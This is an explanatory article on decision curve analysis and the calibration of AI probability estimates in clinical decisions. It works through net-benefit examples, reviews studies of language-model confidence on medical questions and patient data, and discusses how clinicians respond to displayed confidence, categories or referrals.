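Decision curve analysis measures whether acting on a system's probabilities leads to better decisions. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. It starts from the threshold probability p, the lowest chance of illness at which the doctor would act. A doctor with a threshold of 10% accepts up to nine needless tests for each ill patient found, so a needless test counts one ninth as much as a found illness. In general, the weight is p/(1 − p). (An agent's escalation threshold comes from the same kind of comparison.) If a system flags some of N patients for testing,

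net benefit = (ill patients flagged)/N − (healthy patients flagged)/N × p/(1 − p)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and two AI systems flag patients using a risk threshold of 10%. Both systems rank the patients in the same order, but the second understates their risks and so flags fewer of them.

| Strategy | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with accurate probabilities | 90 | 210 | 0.067 |
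| System that understates risks | 70 | 80 | 0.061 |
| Test everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Test no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first system's net benefit is 0.090 − 0.210/9, or 0.067, equivalent to finding 67 ill patients per 1,000 with no needless tests. Testing everyone has a net benefit of zero because the harm of 900 needless tests equals the benefit of finding all 100 ill patients.

The second system is the worse guide, even though it classifies more patients correctly (890 against 780). The first system flags 150 patients whom the second does not, and 20 of them (13%) are ill. A doctor with a 10% threshold would want to test that group.

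Some researchers call miscalibration "clinically harmful" if it makes a system worse than both testing everyone and testing no one. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, use the term more broadly, because a system can do better than both defaults and still lose much of the benefit it could have had. The second system in the table loses about 8% of that benefit.

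### Good ranking with bad probabilities

Doctors and patients differ in how they weigh a missed illness against a needless test, so a decision curve shows the net benefit at every reasonable threshold, much as a Murphy diagram shows the loss at every cost ratio. It also shows the net benefit of testing everyone and of testing no one.

A system can rank patients well and still do worse than one of these defaults. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a 40% risk of illness, 600 have a 9% risk and 300 have a 2% risk. Three systems sort the patients into these groups perfectly, so they have the same AUROC, which measures only ranking. But one system states half of each group's true risk, and another states double.

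| Strategy | Net benefit, 5% threshold | Net benefit, 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risks (40%, 9%, 2%) | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| Halved risks (20%, 4.5%, 1%) | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Doubled risks (80%, 18%, 4%) | 0.062 | −0.013 |
| Test everyone | 0.053 | −0.059 |
| Test no one | 0 | 0 |

At the 5% threshold, the system that halves risks estimates the middle group's risk at 4.5%, so the doctor leaves all 600 patients untested, although 54 of them are ill. The doctor would do better to ignore the system and test everyone. At the 15% threshold, the system that doubles risks estimates the same group's risk at 18%, so the doctor tests all 600, although 91% of them are healthy. The doctor would do better to test no one.

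*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* explains both failures. Using a system is better than testing no one only if the share of flagged patients who are ill is above the threshold. It is better than testing everyone only if the share of unflagged patients who are ill is below the threshold. Overstated risks tend to make the first condition fail and understated risks the second, though either condition can fail by chance in a small sample.

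Each error in the table is harmless at the other threshold. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* likewise notes that net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration close to the treatment threshold. A doctor who orders a test when the stated risk reaches 10% mainly needs to know whether patients with stated risks near 10% actually have about that risk. Expected calibration error doesn't show this, because it averages over all the stated probabilities.

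*Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict prostate cancer. The one with the better AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor could not choose between them on AUROC alone, which measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk.

### Language models on medical exam questions

According to the scoping review *Large language models in healthcare*, most tests of language models in medicine don't measure net benefit, and only a minority report calibration. Tests that do report it usually rely on exam questions. Early results were poor. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) put 1,965 questions to 12 models in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, so confidence was almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

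Some newer models are much better calibrated. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average calibration error, at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127. Even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an error of 0.02 to 0.05 on a set of 100 questions, so the two best models may be closer to perfect calibration than they appear.

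The error varied even more by specialty than by model. Averaged over all six models, it was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident.

Exam questions also always include the right answer among their options, whereas a doctor's own list of suspected illnesses may not. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions, then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows the results for two of the models.

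| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Average confidence on the original questions | 80.9% | 90.9% |
| Chose "insufficient information" after the change | 19.2% | 38.2% |
| Average confidence after the change | 69.1% | 86.3% |
| Wrong with over 80% confidence after the change | 18.6% | 42.8% |

GPT-5 was almost perfectly calibrated on the original questions. After the change, its accuracy fell by 64 points, counting "insufficient information" as the right answer, but its confidence fell by only 12. It still made far fewer confident errors than GPT-4o, although it chose the safe option half as often.

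The test is somewhat unfair because the questions still contained all their clinical details. It might be reasonable for a model not to call the information insufficient if it had worked out the answer but couldn't find it among the options. Still, the result is a good reason to ask a model an open question before giving it a list of options.

A model can also be poorly calibrated on one kind of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time in most conditions, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%. When signs of moderate Alzheimer-type decline conflicted with signs of depression, it got only four of nine cases right, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine cases are too few to estimate the error rate, but doctors often have to distinguish Alzheimer-type decline from depression.

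### Predictions for 216 patients

Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, provide stronger evidence because they used the records of 216 real patients. All had been in intensive care in Antalya, Turkey, after a burst artery caused bleeding around the brain. Some such patients later lose blood supply to part of the brain, usually between the third and fourteenth day. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists predicted who would have this complication, first using data from day 1, then adding day 3 and then day 5. The complication occurred in 60 of the 201 patients with a clear outcome.

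The model's AUROC rose from 0.703 with one day of data to 0.747 with three days, and the specialists' AUROCs ranged from 0.712 to 0.764. The rise disappeared when the researchers left out patients whose complication had begun by day 5, so the later data may have helped mainly by revealing problems already under way. A standard score for brain swelling at admission had an AUROC of 0.716 on its own.

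The model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated at first, then somewhat too high. With all three days of data, a stated 50% corresponded to a true risk of about 41%. Its Brier scores were 0.183 to 0.189, compared with 0.21 for giving every patient the average risk. Its net benefit exceeded that of both defaults at low to moderate thresholds, and was about the same as the specialists'.

The model also gave a separate confidence in each prediction, but this was nearly useless for telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. It averaged about 74% when the prediction was correct and 73% when it was incorrect. About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75% or more were wrong. That is roughly the error rate to expect at 75% confidence, although Ay and colleagues treat it as a sign of unreliability. The confidence also changed more when the researchers repeated a question.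 A doctor would do better to ask a model for the probability of the illness than for its confidence in a diagnosis.

The model labelled fewer patients low-risk than the specialists did. Among patients who later had the complication, it labelled 3% to 12% low-risk, depending on how much data it had, while the specialists labelled 12% to 23% low-risk. Among patients who did not, the model labelled 30.5% low-risk and the specialists about 53%. For every 100 patients, using the model would therefore have caught about three more cases and raised about 16 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a case is more than about five times as bad as monitoring a patient needlessly.

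These results come from one hospital and exclude patients who died or moved elsewhere before day 5, who were generally sicker. Another hospital would need to check the probabilities on its own patients.

### How people respond to displayed confidence

A well-calibrated probability helps a patient only if the doctor responds to it sensibly. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini note in *Calibrating Reliance* that clinicians both over-rely on AI advice and neglect it when it would help.

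In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) offer doctors advice based on a five-condition study of 272 people. They report that showing an AI's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not. They say the information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the original study, which supports only part of this. The participants were American adults recruited online, not clinicians, and they guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Each made 40 guesses, and the AI was wrong on eight of them.

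| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Showing ordinary confidence scores therefore helped at least as much as showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases, a result the 2026 abstract doesn't mention. Both groups also did slightly better than the AI, which scored 80%. Each group had only about 50 people, so the one-point difference between these two could easily be chance, and the study can't rule out a modest benefit from stating overall accuracy.

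Both displays also misled people. The researchers made sure that the displayed figure was high for four of the AI's eight errors. In these cases, the odds that participants followed the AI were 2.8 times as high with confidence scores as with the prediction alone, and 1.9 times as high with accuracy on similar cases. When the figure was low, confidence scores reduced the odds by about 40%, and accuracy on similar cases reduced them by about 45%. Accuracy on similar cases may have misled people less than confidence scores did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

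Participants also learned the right answer after every guess, so they could learn how far to trust the figures, whereas doctors often learn the outcome weeks later or never. Still, an earlier experiment also supports describing to people how an AI performs on particular kinds of case. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) studied 225 people who judged reviews, satellite images and birds, and found that such descriptions could make them more accurate.

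Wording also affects reliance. Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But…"*, in which participants answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person phrases such as the one in the title made participants agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Such hedges help only if the model uses them mostly when it is likely to be wrong.

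Bad advice can mislead even trained professionals. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes research in which nurses judged whether patients were emergencies. They handled routine cases easily on their own, but consistently misjudged such cases when they saw a misleading AI prediction.

### A number, a category or a referral

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's uncertainty a clinician should see. The main argument for showing a number is that each doctor can compare it with the threshold that suits the patient. Boie and colleagues want confidence to be visible because communicating uncertainty can reduce over-reliance. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) cites evidence that well-calibrated confidence scores help people rely on AI appropriately. Ay and colleagues warn that an unreliable score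 could create unwarranted trust. Behzad and colleagues note that people often reason badly with probabilities, for instance by ignoring how rare a condition is.

Categories such as "low" and "high" are quicker to read than percentages and don't suggest more precision than the system has. Ay and colleagues had their specialists choose among four ranges of probability, partly to reduce fatigue. But categories discard information. When the researchers sorted the model's own probabilities into the same four ranges, its AUROC with one day of data fell from 0.703 to 0.666. The lowest range ran from 0% to 25%, so a doctor whose threshold for testing was 10% couldn't have told which patients in that range to test. A category is more useful if its boundary matches the doctor's threshold for acting, but then whoever designs the display makes part of the doctor's decision.

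The third option is to hide the uncertainty and have software refer doubtful cases to a clinician, so that nobody has to interpret a percentage. Boie and colleagues suggest using well-calibrated scores this way, but note that a stricter rule also withholds more correct answers.

Referring low-confidence cases fails if the model's confidence doesn't fall on hard ones. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three models on patients' photographs of their skin. Average confidence in the first diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, and it was nearly the same for cases dermatologists found easy and cases they found hard. A rule that referred low-confidence cases would have missed the hard ones. Doctors might also take the absence of a referral as reassurance, with no confidence score to give them reason for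 doubt.

When a decision has a low threshold, the strongest case is for showing the doctor a number along with the AI's past record. A display might read "12% risk; of the last 200 patients given 10% to 15%, 31 had the illness". The doctor can then see that the true risk is probably nearer 16% and judge how well past cases support the figure. With 200 patients, the observed rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the hospital has no such record for a group of patients, the display should say so, and the doctor should decide whether to test without using the AI's probability.
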